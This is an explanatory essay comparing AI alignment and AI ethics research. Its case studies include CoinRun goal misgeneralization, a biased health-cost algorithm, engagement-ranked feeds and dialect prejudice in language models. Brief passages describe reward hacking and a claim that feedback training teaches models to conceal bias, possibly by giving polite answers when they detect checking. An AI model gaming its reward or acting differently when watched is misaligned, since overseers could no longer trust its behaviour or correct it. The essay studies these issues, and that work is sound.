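# Whether alignment's concern with what AI systems want is relevant to debates about accountability and harm

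## The two fields and the question between them

AI alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers or operators want. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, power and harm, both in AI systems and in the institutions that use them. Researchers in both fields worry about what AI does to people. They disagree about whether knowing what a system was trying to do helps when the system has hurt someone or might do so.

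The worry behind alignment is older than the field. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) recounts the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that people who cannot interfere with a machine's decisions had better be certain that its purpose matches theirs. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal beginnings of both alignment and AI ethics to the mid-2010s. Alignment was at first the main focus of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent dangerous failures of AI, and grew out of writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines that might threaten human survival. AI ethics came from a longer tradition of studying algorithms in society, and it grew once systems in ordinary use began to do visible, documented harm. Its researchers settled on principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and gave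 special weight to the experience of the communities affected.

The two groups also tend to focus on different time frames. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) find that ethics researchers focus mostly on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate risks from what AI can do. The network analysis in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) shows few links between the two literatures.

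Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a regulator or a parliament. A company can clearly be the actor. A program can print an explanation of its output, but it is hard to say what facing consequences would mean for a program. So the actor will normally be the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it on people. Under this definition, the developer or deployer has to explain facts about the system's goals as part of its account, and the system does not take their place in front of the forum.

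### What the definition of alignment leaves out

The definition of alignment at the head of this section follows Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In a December 2022 forum post, *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano (2022) described his work as the technical problem of building systems that are "trying to do what their designer wants them to do". A year earlier, in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he had called this property by the more specific name "intent alignment".

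Whether a system is aligned in Christiano's sense depends on what it is "trying" to do, which is separate from how competent it is. Suppose a medical chatbot tries to recommend the dose that its designers would want, but gets the dose wrong because its drug tables are out of date. The chatbot is still aligned in this sense, but that doesn't help the patient.

The definition also leaves out whether the designer's wishes are good. A system that tries to find which tenants a landlord can most profitably evict may be perfectly aligned with the landlord. The tenants are third parties, people whom a system affects but who give it no instructions, and the definition takes account of them only as far as the designer cares about them. Anyone who comes to alignment from AI ethics will quickly notice these omissions, because many of the harms that ethics researchers study involve a system that works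 badly or serves a bad purpose.

Christiano told Filan that many risks from AI are not failures of alignment, and the ones he found most frightening concerned how AI might change the way people talk to each other and work out what they want. He said that comparing a misaligned AI to a bad employee was "not that bad", except that one should imagine ten bad employees for every human being, doing almost all of the important thinking.

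### Goals that people set and goals that systems learn

In alignment research, saying that a system wants an outcome, or has it as a goal, can mean only that it has a stable tendency to bring that outcome about across varied situations. A chess program that reaches checkmate from thousands of different positions wants to win in this sense, whether or not it feels anything. Philosophers have developed similar positions. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that one can understand language models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has desires if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. This view does not require consciousness or sentience.

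A trained system's learned goal, which is what it tends to bring about, can differ from its specified objective, which is the measure its designers tell it to optimise. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard demonstration, using a video game called CoinRun. A computer-controlled player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the player still ran competently to the end of the level and missed the coin.

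The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. If the player died or got stuck, it lacked skill. If it reached the end but missed the coin, it had the skill and used it for something else. *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* describes a stranger case, in which a player learned to visit a set of spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", the player kept following its new partner even as it received penalties.

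Nobody wrote a bad objective in either experiment. Both therefore differ from what *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people intended and a system does harm by pursuing it. The difference matters to anyone who wants an explanation from a developer, because a misspecified objective is something a person chose and could have to defend. Nobody chose the CoinRun player's learned goal, although people did choose the training levels and could have moved the coin during training.

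Training modern chatbots involves another layer, because no one can write down "be helpful and honest" as a quantity to optimise. Developers use people's preferences instead. They begin with a language model, which has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a passage. The model produces different answers to the same question, and human evaluators mark which they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers by how much people would probably approve of them. The language model then produces more answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe today's language models as heavily reliant on it.

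The score in this procedure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. It can be wrong because the evaluators approved of the wrong answers or because the reward model misjudged what they would approve of. A system can also find ways to score well without doing what anyone intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Bo and colleagues also criticize the procedure for using people as a training signal without studying them. A developer can learn little from an evaluator's preference between two answers about how months of using the system affect someone, and even less about how the system affects people who never rated an answer but have a deployer use it on them.

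In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) think that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They consider an earlier proposal that a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its movements well. Without the cheese, they point out, aimless wandering looks exactly like the pursuit of cheese, since no route is better than any other. They also argue that behaviour may not show how specific a goal is. Winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin are different goals, but a player's behaviour may fit both. In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness is really a measurement of how well a formal model fits the system.

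The CoinRun player is a small example of their point. The original paper describes the player's learned goal as "move right", while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes it as "go to the end of the level". Moving the coin does not settle which is correct. Both descriptions predict that the player will miss the coin, so for some purposes the difference hardly matters. It would matter a lot if a developer's defence rested on one description and a victim's complaint on the other. The thin sense of "want" is safe to use when the plausible descriptions of a goal predict the same behaviour, but it becomes less reliable when they differ.

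### Three positions

Christiano's post is more moderate than its title, which suggests he thinks alignment has nothing to do with present-day AI. He wrote that existing systems are already misaligned, in the sense that they often do things their designers did not want. ChatGPT, then newly released, made up facts and often justified itself when challenged. AI systems would also say offensive things or help users break the law, against their makers' wishes. He wrote that researchers could apply alignment techniques to these faults and learn from doing so.

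Christiano wanted to keep alignment separate from decisions about how to use the control it would give. Developers would decide whether their chatbots produce sexual content or comment on politics, customers could go elsewhere, and legislators would decide what to restrict. He did not see it as his role as an alignment researcher to push for or against any of those decisions, with one exception. He thought developers should not deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, and he put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI at around 10–20%. He feared that companies would use alignment techniques to make chatbots bland, that irritated users would come to think of alignment as censorship, and that the work on catastrophe would suffer as a result.

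A reader objected in the comments that a technique for making AI obey its designer could help concentrate power in the designer's hands. Christiano answered that people who dislike an application of AI should try to block that application, or AI development altogether, instead of opposing research that reduces the risk. That is reasonable advice for people who have some means of blocking AI projects, but a large part of AI ethics is about whether the people AI systems hurt have such means.

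On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to hypothetical risks and away from harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Language that anthropomorphises automated systems, they wrote, lures people into trusting the output and "misattributes agency". They concluded that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

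The claim that builders should answer for harm caused by AI systems does not depend on the claim that those systems lack real agency. The claim about agency still has support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the subject, finds no strong evidence that these systems genuinely have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them in certain contexts. But builders could be the right people to hold to account even if AI systems turned out to have goals in the fullest sense, just as a dog's owner may have to answer for a bite even if the dog wanted to bite.

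The complaint about digital minds doesn't fully apply to Christiano either, since his definition can be read with the thin sense of "trying", which doesn't require sentience. It does apply when such language is used outside the research literature. A company that tells the public "the model decided" benefits from the rich sense of the word while having evidence only for the thin one. Gebru and colleagues also ask companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, which anyone trying to trace a learned goal back to its source would also want.

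Stephen Casper replied to Christiano on the Effective Altruism Forum, calling the post "a reply but not an objection". He agreed about the risk of a backlash but disagreed that work on existential safety is separate from near-term applications, among which he included self-driving cars, recommender systems, AI weapons, unemployment, and systems that treat people unfairly. He argued that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, for the same reasons that health and poverty do, and that work on them teaches lessons. A good recommender system, for example, would have to separate what people truly want from what they seem to want, which is an everyday alignment problem. Dealing with discriminatory AI would require laws that define harm and give people recourse, and those laws might later hinder riskier systems. Finally, he made the political argument that safety researchers had turned people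 who should have been allies into critics, partly by dismissing their work.

The claim about lessons most needs evidence. Casper said he found it "incredibly hard to imagine" that solving near-term problems would not yield useful tools for later ones, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than evidence that tools have carried over. His argument that present harms matter in themselves doesn't need such evidence, because someone who expects no tools to carry over could still think that an unfair loan decision deserves attention.

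### What "relevant" can mean

These writers are partly talking past each other, because a system's goals can be relevant to a harm in some ways without being relevant in others. Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to screen applicants for a flat, and it rejects a woman who would have paid her rent on time.

The system's goal may explain what happened. Perhaps the landlord told it to minimise missed payments, and it did so by rejecting everyone with a short credit history. Perhaps it learned, without being asked, to avoid certain neighbourhoods because they were associated with missed payments in the old records. But if a clerk typed in the wrong name, the system's goal doesn't explain what happened.

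Knowing the goal may also help to predict the next harm. A system that has learned to avoid poor neighbourhoods will probably do it again in another city, while the clerk's slip is little help in predicting what will happen to the next application. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls an understanding of a system's goals "foundational for explaining, predicting, and governing" advanced AI, because good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable. A capable system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as that serves the goal. The CoinRun player had no such strategy, but its good performance in training still gave no warning of what it would do once the coin moved.

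It is harder to say whether the goal changes who is answerable. A landlord who chose a harsh objective seems in a different position from one who bought a system with a hidden learned tendency, and in the second case the woman might hold the developer answerable instead. But two people could agree about what the system was pursuing and still disagree about who owes her an explanation. Some philosophers fear that neither the landlord nor the developer could fairly be blamed, which they call a responsibility gap.

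The system's goal may affect the remedy even where it doesn't affect accountability. Offering the woman the flat would correct her case but wouldn't help the next applicant. If the fault lies in the specified objective, the landlord can change the instruction. If it lies in a goal the system learned, the system needs retraining and then testing in situations unlike those in the old records. If landlords should not be sorting people this way at all, a better-aligned screening system would not fix the problem.

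Last, research on what AI systems want may compete with cases like the woman's for money, researchers and newspaper space. Gebru and colleagues made this charge against the pause letter when they called it dangerous "to distract ourselves" with visions of utopia or apocalypse. Evidence about what the screening system was pursuing cannot settle the charge, because research on goals could still take too much attention from tenants even if the system's goals fully explained the woman's rejection.

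## When the objective given to a system harms one group more than another

The landlord who told a screening system to minimise missed payments was using them as a proxy for how good a tenant is. A proxy like this can leave one group much worse off than another, even if the system predicts missed payments perfectly and nobody involved bears that group any ill will.

### How an accurate prediction can be unfair

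Suppose a health service runs a programme of extra nursing for its sickest patients. It can't observe how much care each patient needs, N, but it has a record of how much it spent on each of them, C. Spending depends on need and also on access, a, which is the share of the care they need that patients manage to get:

C = a × N

City patients live near their clinics and get all the care they need, so for them a = 1. Rural patients live far from theirs and get three quarters of the care they need, so for them a = 0.75. The service buys a system that predicts each patient's cost, and the service offers the programme to everyone whose predicted cost is at least 12.

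Even if the system never makes a mistake, it treats equally sick city and rural patients differently. A city patient with a need of 12 costs 12 and gets a place. A rural patient with the same need costs 0.75 × 12 = 9. The system correctly predicts 9, so she doesn't get a place. She would qualify only if her need reached 16, because 0.75 × 16 = 12. Rural patients with needs between 12 and 16 miss the programme because they had already received less care than they needed.

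An auditor could easily overlook this. Auditors often check a system's calibration, which means checking that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. City and rural patients who score 12 both go on to cost 12, so the system is well calibrated for cost. It is badly calibrated for need, because the city patients with that score have a need of 12 and the rural ones have a need of 16. More data or a better model would not help, since the predictions contain no errors to remove. Hiding patients' addresses would not help either if the system still used last year's costs, which are lower for rural patients for the same reason.

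### The algorithm that predicted cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a commercial product that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

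The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients who scored above the 55th. The researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, the quantity it predicted and what later happened to the patients, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial system.

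At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. A simulation of a fairer programme repeatedly swapped a healthier White patient above the cutoff for a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

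The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. In the terms of the worked example, *a* was lower for Black patients, although in reality it was not a single number, since they had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis.

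Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point instead to transport, jobs and childcare, to discrimination by doctors, and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black.

The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data to learn how much the choice of target mattered. The algorithms differed only in their label, the quantity each one learned to predict. Each row below describes the 3% of patients whom one algorithm scored highest.

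| What the algorithm predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted one another's targets fairly well, and a developer could have defended choosing any of them. Yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row of the table to the bottom.

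Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. This matters for accountability because a hospital might well defend itself by saying that a doctor always made the final decision.

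The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and got the same result, which suggests the problem was not limited to one hospital. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

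### What happened after the study

Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sold the product, Impact Pro. According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had shown its model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." This was true, and the health service in the worked example could say the same to its rural patients. The company also called the algorithm "just one of many data elements", according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. That is a weak defence, at least at the hospital in the study, given the figures on doctors' decisions.

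New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth that the algorithm's results, "whether intentional or not, are unacceptable and are unlawful in New York", as quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Optum worked with the researchers on a fix, and Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the study's authors, found it inconceivable that other companies' algorithms did not have the same flaw, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) recounts that Congress asked a federal health agency in 2020 to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity. Impact Pro did not use race as an input, so a review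 that checked only for that would have missed its bias.

Later research has made the fault easier to find and added another way to reduce it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that identifies the least biased label from a sample of 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) kept cost as the label and compared a model that used all the available information with a simpler one that left out past spending and demographic details. They used synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the original records. The simpler model found more patients with serious health needs, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried.

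The worked example shows how a model can do better with less information. Suppose the system is given only each patient's current need, and there are as many rural patients as city patients at every level of need. Its best prediction for anyone with a need of 12 is now the average of the two groups' costs, 12 and 9, which is 10.5. It gets everyone's cost wrong, but it gives equally sick people the same score.

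Changing the label has limits too. A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because a doctor has to see a patient to diagnose them. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that measured outcomes may reflect access to care more than the burden of disease. Even a perfect measure of need would only give rural patients a fair chance at the programme, and they would still go without a quarter of their ordinary care.

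### What people click on and what they want to see

Social media companies face a similar choice of target. They cannot observe directly whether a post was worth someone's time, so they mostly rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including reposts, lingering on a post for at least two minutes, and replies, which counted whether they were furious or delighted.

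In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far this proxy departs from what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all twenty tweets in shuffled order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them. Some people choose to follow angry accounts, so the comparison with recent tweets helps separate the algorithm's effect from the users' own choices.

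The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers ordinarily vary. Compared with the recent tweets, the tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and were more hostile to the political side their authors opposed, whether or not that was the reader's own side (0.24 SD). Readers felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection (0.17 SD). They liked it very slightly better overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less (0.18 SD).

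Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user said they wanted to see. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want therefore has its own problems as a proxy, at least for anyone who hopes social media will help people understand their opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced the problem.

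Most of these effects are small and were measured at a single point in time, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Other experiments have found no lasting effect of ranking algorithms on political attitudes. The study gives stronger evidence that engagement differs from what users say they want than it does that ranking by engagement has polarised a country.

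It also doesn't show that one group lost more than another. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of that on the same platform, by then renamed X. The study compared the stated values of 715 American users in late 2024, such as caring or tradition, with the values the algorithm promoted in posts from accounts they followed. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings of values) to 1 (identical rankings), the average match was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a repeat study, the average for Republicans was slightly positive.

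Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and that X gives predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of predicted likes. The algorithm would then learn to show Democrats more such posts. The researchers had only 961 recorded acts of engagement to examine this explanation, and they say it still needs a causal test.

### Whether this is the alignment problem

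Some writers think that cases like these and the failures that alignment researchers fear are the same problem. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) quote the AI researcher Stuart Russell's warning that people may "perhaps inadvertently, imbue machines with objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own". Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) covers both biased risk scores and misbehaving game-playing agents. Funding also links the two. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded to work on alignment, funded the Twitter study, as Milli and colleagues stated in their 2023 preprint.

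The argument is that when a proxy differs from the purpose behind it, a machine optimizes the proxy, and a more competent machine does so more reliably. This is true of a cost predictor in a hospital, and it would be true of a far more powerful system that ran a company or a power grid. On this view, a more powerful machine makes the same mistake with higher stakes, so anyone who learns to catch it in hospitals is learning something about alignment.

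The argument describes well how the mistake begins, but the cases differ in what happens next. Impact Pro only produced scores. It passed on a gap between cost and need that came from decades of unequal access to care, but it did not search for ways to widen that gap. Alignment researchers worry most about systems that act on the world and find new ways to raise the proxy at the expense of the purpose. Twitter's algorithm comes closer to that, because people may learn to write the kind of post it promotes.

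The system's objective in the hospital case was also easy to identify. The developers chose total cost as the label, and anyone with access to the model could have seen this. The case is good evidence that specified objectives matter to questions of harm, but it provides little evidence about the value of investigating learned goals, such as those in the CoinRun experiments, which nobody had written down.

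The cases also differ in who is harmed. In the usual alignment scenario, the designer is among the victims, because the machine fails to do what the designer wanted. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most technical work on alignment imagines one person with one machine. In the hospital case, the proxy worked tolerably on average but failed for a particular group, so a researcher who looked only at average performance would have seen little wrong. Fairness researchers have had good reason to ask whom a proxy fails as well as how often it fails.

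Gabriel and Ghazavi try to connect alignment with debates about harm through the term "social value misalignment", which describes systems that conflict with fairness or with what a society wants from them. The term fits the hospital case well, but they also apply it to facial analysis software that works poorly for women and for people who are not white. Such software may have the right objective but too few examples of some faces to achieve it. If every unfair result counts as misalignment, the term no longer distinguishes a bad objective from a lack of skill.

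### Ordinary choices by developers and institutions

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) think that the vocabulary of AI safety misdirects people's attention. They match three problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, with real cases. The 2016 paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind and the system produced harmful, unexpected results.

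In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to identify her as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. The car was experimental, so Uber had every reason to expect mistakes. Its managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could override Autopilot, as safety researchers would recommend, but relied on it too heavily to react in time.

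Raji and Dobbe also discuss the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Subscribers sued over the contest's exposure of their private records. Netflix gained from better recommendations while its subscribers bore the risk to their privacy. Raji and Dobbe object to an "assumption of benevolent designer intent" in safety research, since those who control a system may knowingly build it against the interests of people with less power. They add that harm can occur before a system makes any decision, for example to the badly paid workers who label its data. Dobbe renewed the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

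A handful of chosen cases can't establish how often institutions are to blame, and Raji and Dobbe call their paper an initial investigation. But the car crashes show that a correct account of what a system was doing can leave out the most important cause. Another of their cases fits the one-problem argument rather well. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on a version of IBM's Watson that was meant to advise on treatment. Privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed how doctors treated some lung cancers, on evidence that included just four lung patients, Watson did not change its advice. This was a failure of a proxy that the developers used because of an institution's circumstances.

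The same goes for Impact Pro. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that data scientists may not have understood how unequal access would affect a cost label, compliance teams may not have known how to test for that effect, and doctors may not have known what a low score could mean. All of these can be true while cost was also the wrong thing to predict.

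### When the deployer wanted the proxy

A harder objection is that the proxy often measured what the system's owner wanted. UnitedHealth said that its model was designed to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call that choice "reasonable", since the programmes existed partly to save money and most of the industry did the same. Twitter sold advertising, so it had an obvious interest in keeping people on the site. If the owner of a system wants what the proxy measures, the system is aligned with its owner, and it seems misleading to call the result an alignment failure. People outside the company may then mistake a conflict of interest for a technical error.

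The best reply is that we can't tell which of these happened without comparing the proxy with a purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues say the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. If that was the purpose, total cost was a poor label and the company should change it. If the purpose was to save money, the company would have to defend total cost as a way to do that, and the table above makes it harder to defend. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. The algorithm that predicted avoidable costs found more of those costs than the one that predicted total costs, and it also selected more Black patients.

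If a company really did want only to predict total spending, the system's objective would match the company's purpose. Critics would then have to object to the purpose itself and argue about whose wants the system ought to serve. It isn't yet clear how often social media platforms' objectives match their owners' purposes in this way. Milli and colleagues report that some platforms kept more users when they took survey answers into account, and that in one experiment, showing people fewer hostile posts did not reduce likes and shares. So the owners' and users' interests may conflict less than critics suppose.

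New York's regulators called the results unlawful whether or not anyone intended them, so they did not need to settle what UnitedHealth had wanted. But they also traced the results to a decision the company could reverse, which was to rely on past spending. A patient with a low score could not have done this, because it took a study by researchers who had the algorithm's inputs, its label and the health records of nearly 50,000 people.

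## When training gives a model biases nobody asked for

The developers of Impact Pro chose the quantity it predicted, but nobody asks a language model to give lower ratings to people who write in a particular dialect. Developers usually try to train such biases out, yet researchers keep finding them, including in models that pass the usual checks for prejudice.

An alignment researcher might say that such a model has learned to want the wrong thing, like the CoinRun player that ran past the coin. A sceptic could answer that it has picked up a statistical pattern from its training text, and that "want" only makes this sound like more than it is. The disagreement affects how developers fix the bias. If it works like a goal, a developer who finds it in one place should expect it in others and may be able to remove it everywhere at once, whereas the developer would have to find and fix a loose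 collection of habits one by one.

If a bias is a goal in the thin sense, it should persist across contexts, so a model with a goal of holding back some group would show the bias in courtrooms as well as in hiring. The bias should also persist when the question is reworded, and it should let us predict what the model does in situations nobody has tested yet.

A bias that fails these checks badly is hardly a goal, but one that passes might not be a goal either. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high does so in every room, and its next reading is easy to predict, but it isn't pursuing a goal. The CoinRun player's behavior was more like pursuing a goal, because it adapted its movements to each new level and still reached the end.

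### Prejudice against a dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect and their translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, they placed each text in a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. They repeated this with tweets that did not match in meaning, and tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4.

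The adjectives that GPT-2 linked most strongly to the dialect were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Psychologists have surveyed Americans' stereotypes of African Americans several times since 1933, and the models' associations came closest to the 1933 results. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, its top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious".

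The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs.

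Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, to GPT-3.5. They scored the models' adjectives using people's ratings of how favourable each one is, from −2 to 2. For African Americans mentioned explicitly, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

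Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training teaches models to conceal their racism, but their results also fit a simpler explanation. Raters know to reject open insults to a named group, and companies filter such insults out of their data. Neither step addresses negative judgments of someone who writes "I be". The training would then have changed the model's responses about named groups without changing those judgments. Concealment would require some link between the two, such as a model that gives the polite answer because it detects that someone is checking.

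Newer models still have the prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in the dialect as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable, although the difference in hireability was statistically significant in only 14. The formality of the texts could partly explain the ratings of tone, but it is a weaker explanation for why 16 models rated speakers of the dialect as less intelligent. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets with the same meaning, and found more bias when the tweets were shown together than when they were shown separately. Rating them together is closer to how a recruiter ranks applicants.

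Dialect prejudice does well on the three checks. It appears in questions about character, jobs and crime, it survives many changes of wording even though its strength varies, and someone could have guessed the direction of the verdicts from the adjectives alone. It still resembles the faulty thermometer more than the CoinRun player. When a researcher asked for a judgement, the models were harsher on speakers of the dialect, but the experiments gave them no opportunity to work towards keeping anyone out of a job. Saying that the models "want" something therefore adds little to the explanation, although a developer who had found the prejudice in one task would need to know how broad it is.

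### How the bias gets in

Part of the explanation is the text that models learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, and that filters meant to clean up the data remove it disproportionately. Hofmann and colleagues add that some online text in the dialect is parody by people who don't speak it.

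Biases may also come from the reward model, which scores answers during training and is the closest thing in the process to a direct record of what the developer is asking for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten publicly available reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every possible one-token answer. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit. Some of the models had about 128,000 tokens and others about 256,000.

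"Love" and "freedom" scored high. In one model, a word for Black people was among the lowest-scoring tokens, along with slurs and words for violent crimes. In another, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, just above a fragment of computer code. The researchers also compared the models with a website where volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things that have Wikipedia pages. Out of more than 7,000 items, the volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

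Another result suggests that these scores don't reflect hostility. Under one of the models, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A hostile model should have scored it highly as an answer to the second question. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for these groups appear often in the examples that raters reject as unsafe, so the reward model learns to penalise any mention of the group. If the model has a goal here, it is to avoid a subject. That could still do harm, for example by making a chatbot less useful to people who ask about their own community.

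Reward models are not usually used to score one-word answers, and the site's volunteers do not represent the public. It is also unclear how much of this carries over to a finished chatbot. The reward models also disagreed with each other a good deal. In the comparison with the website, five of them put "Unconditional love" first and one put "Sports bra" first.

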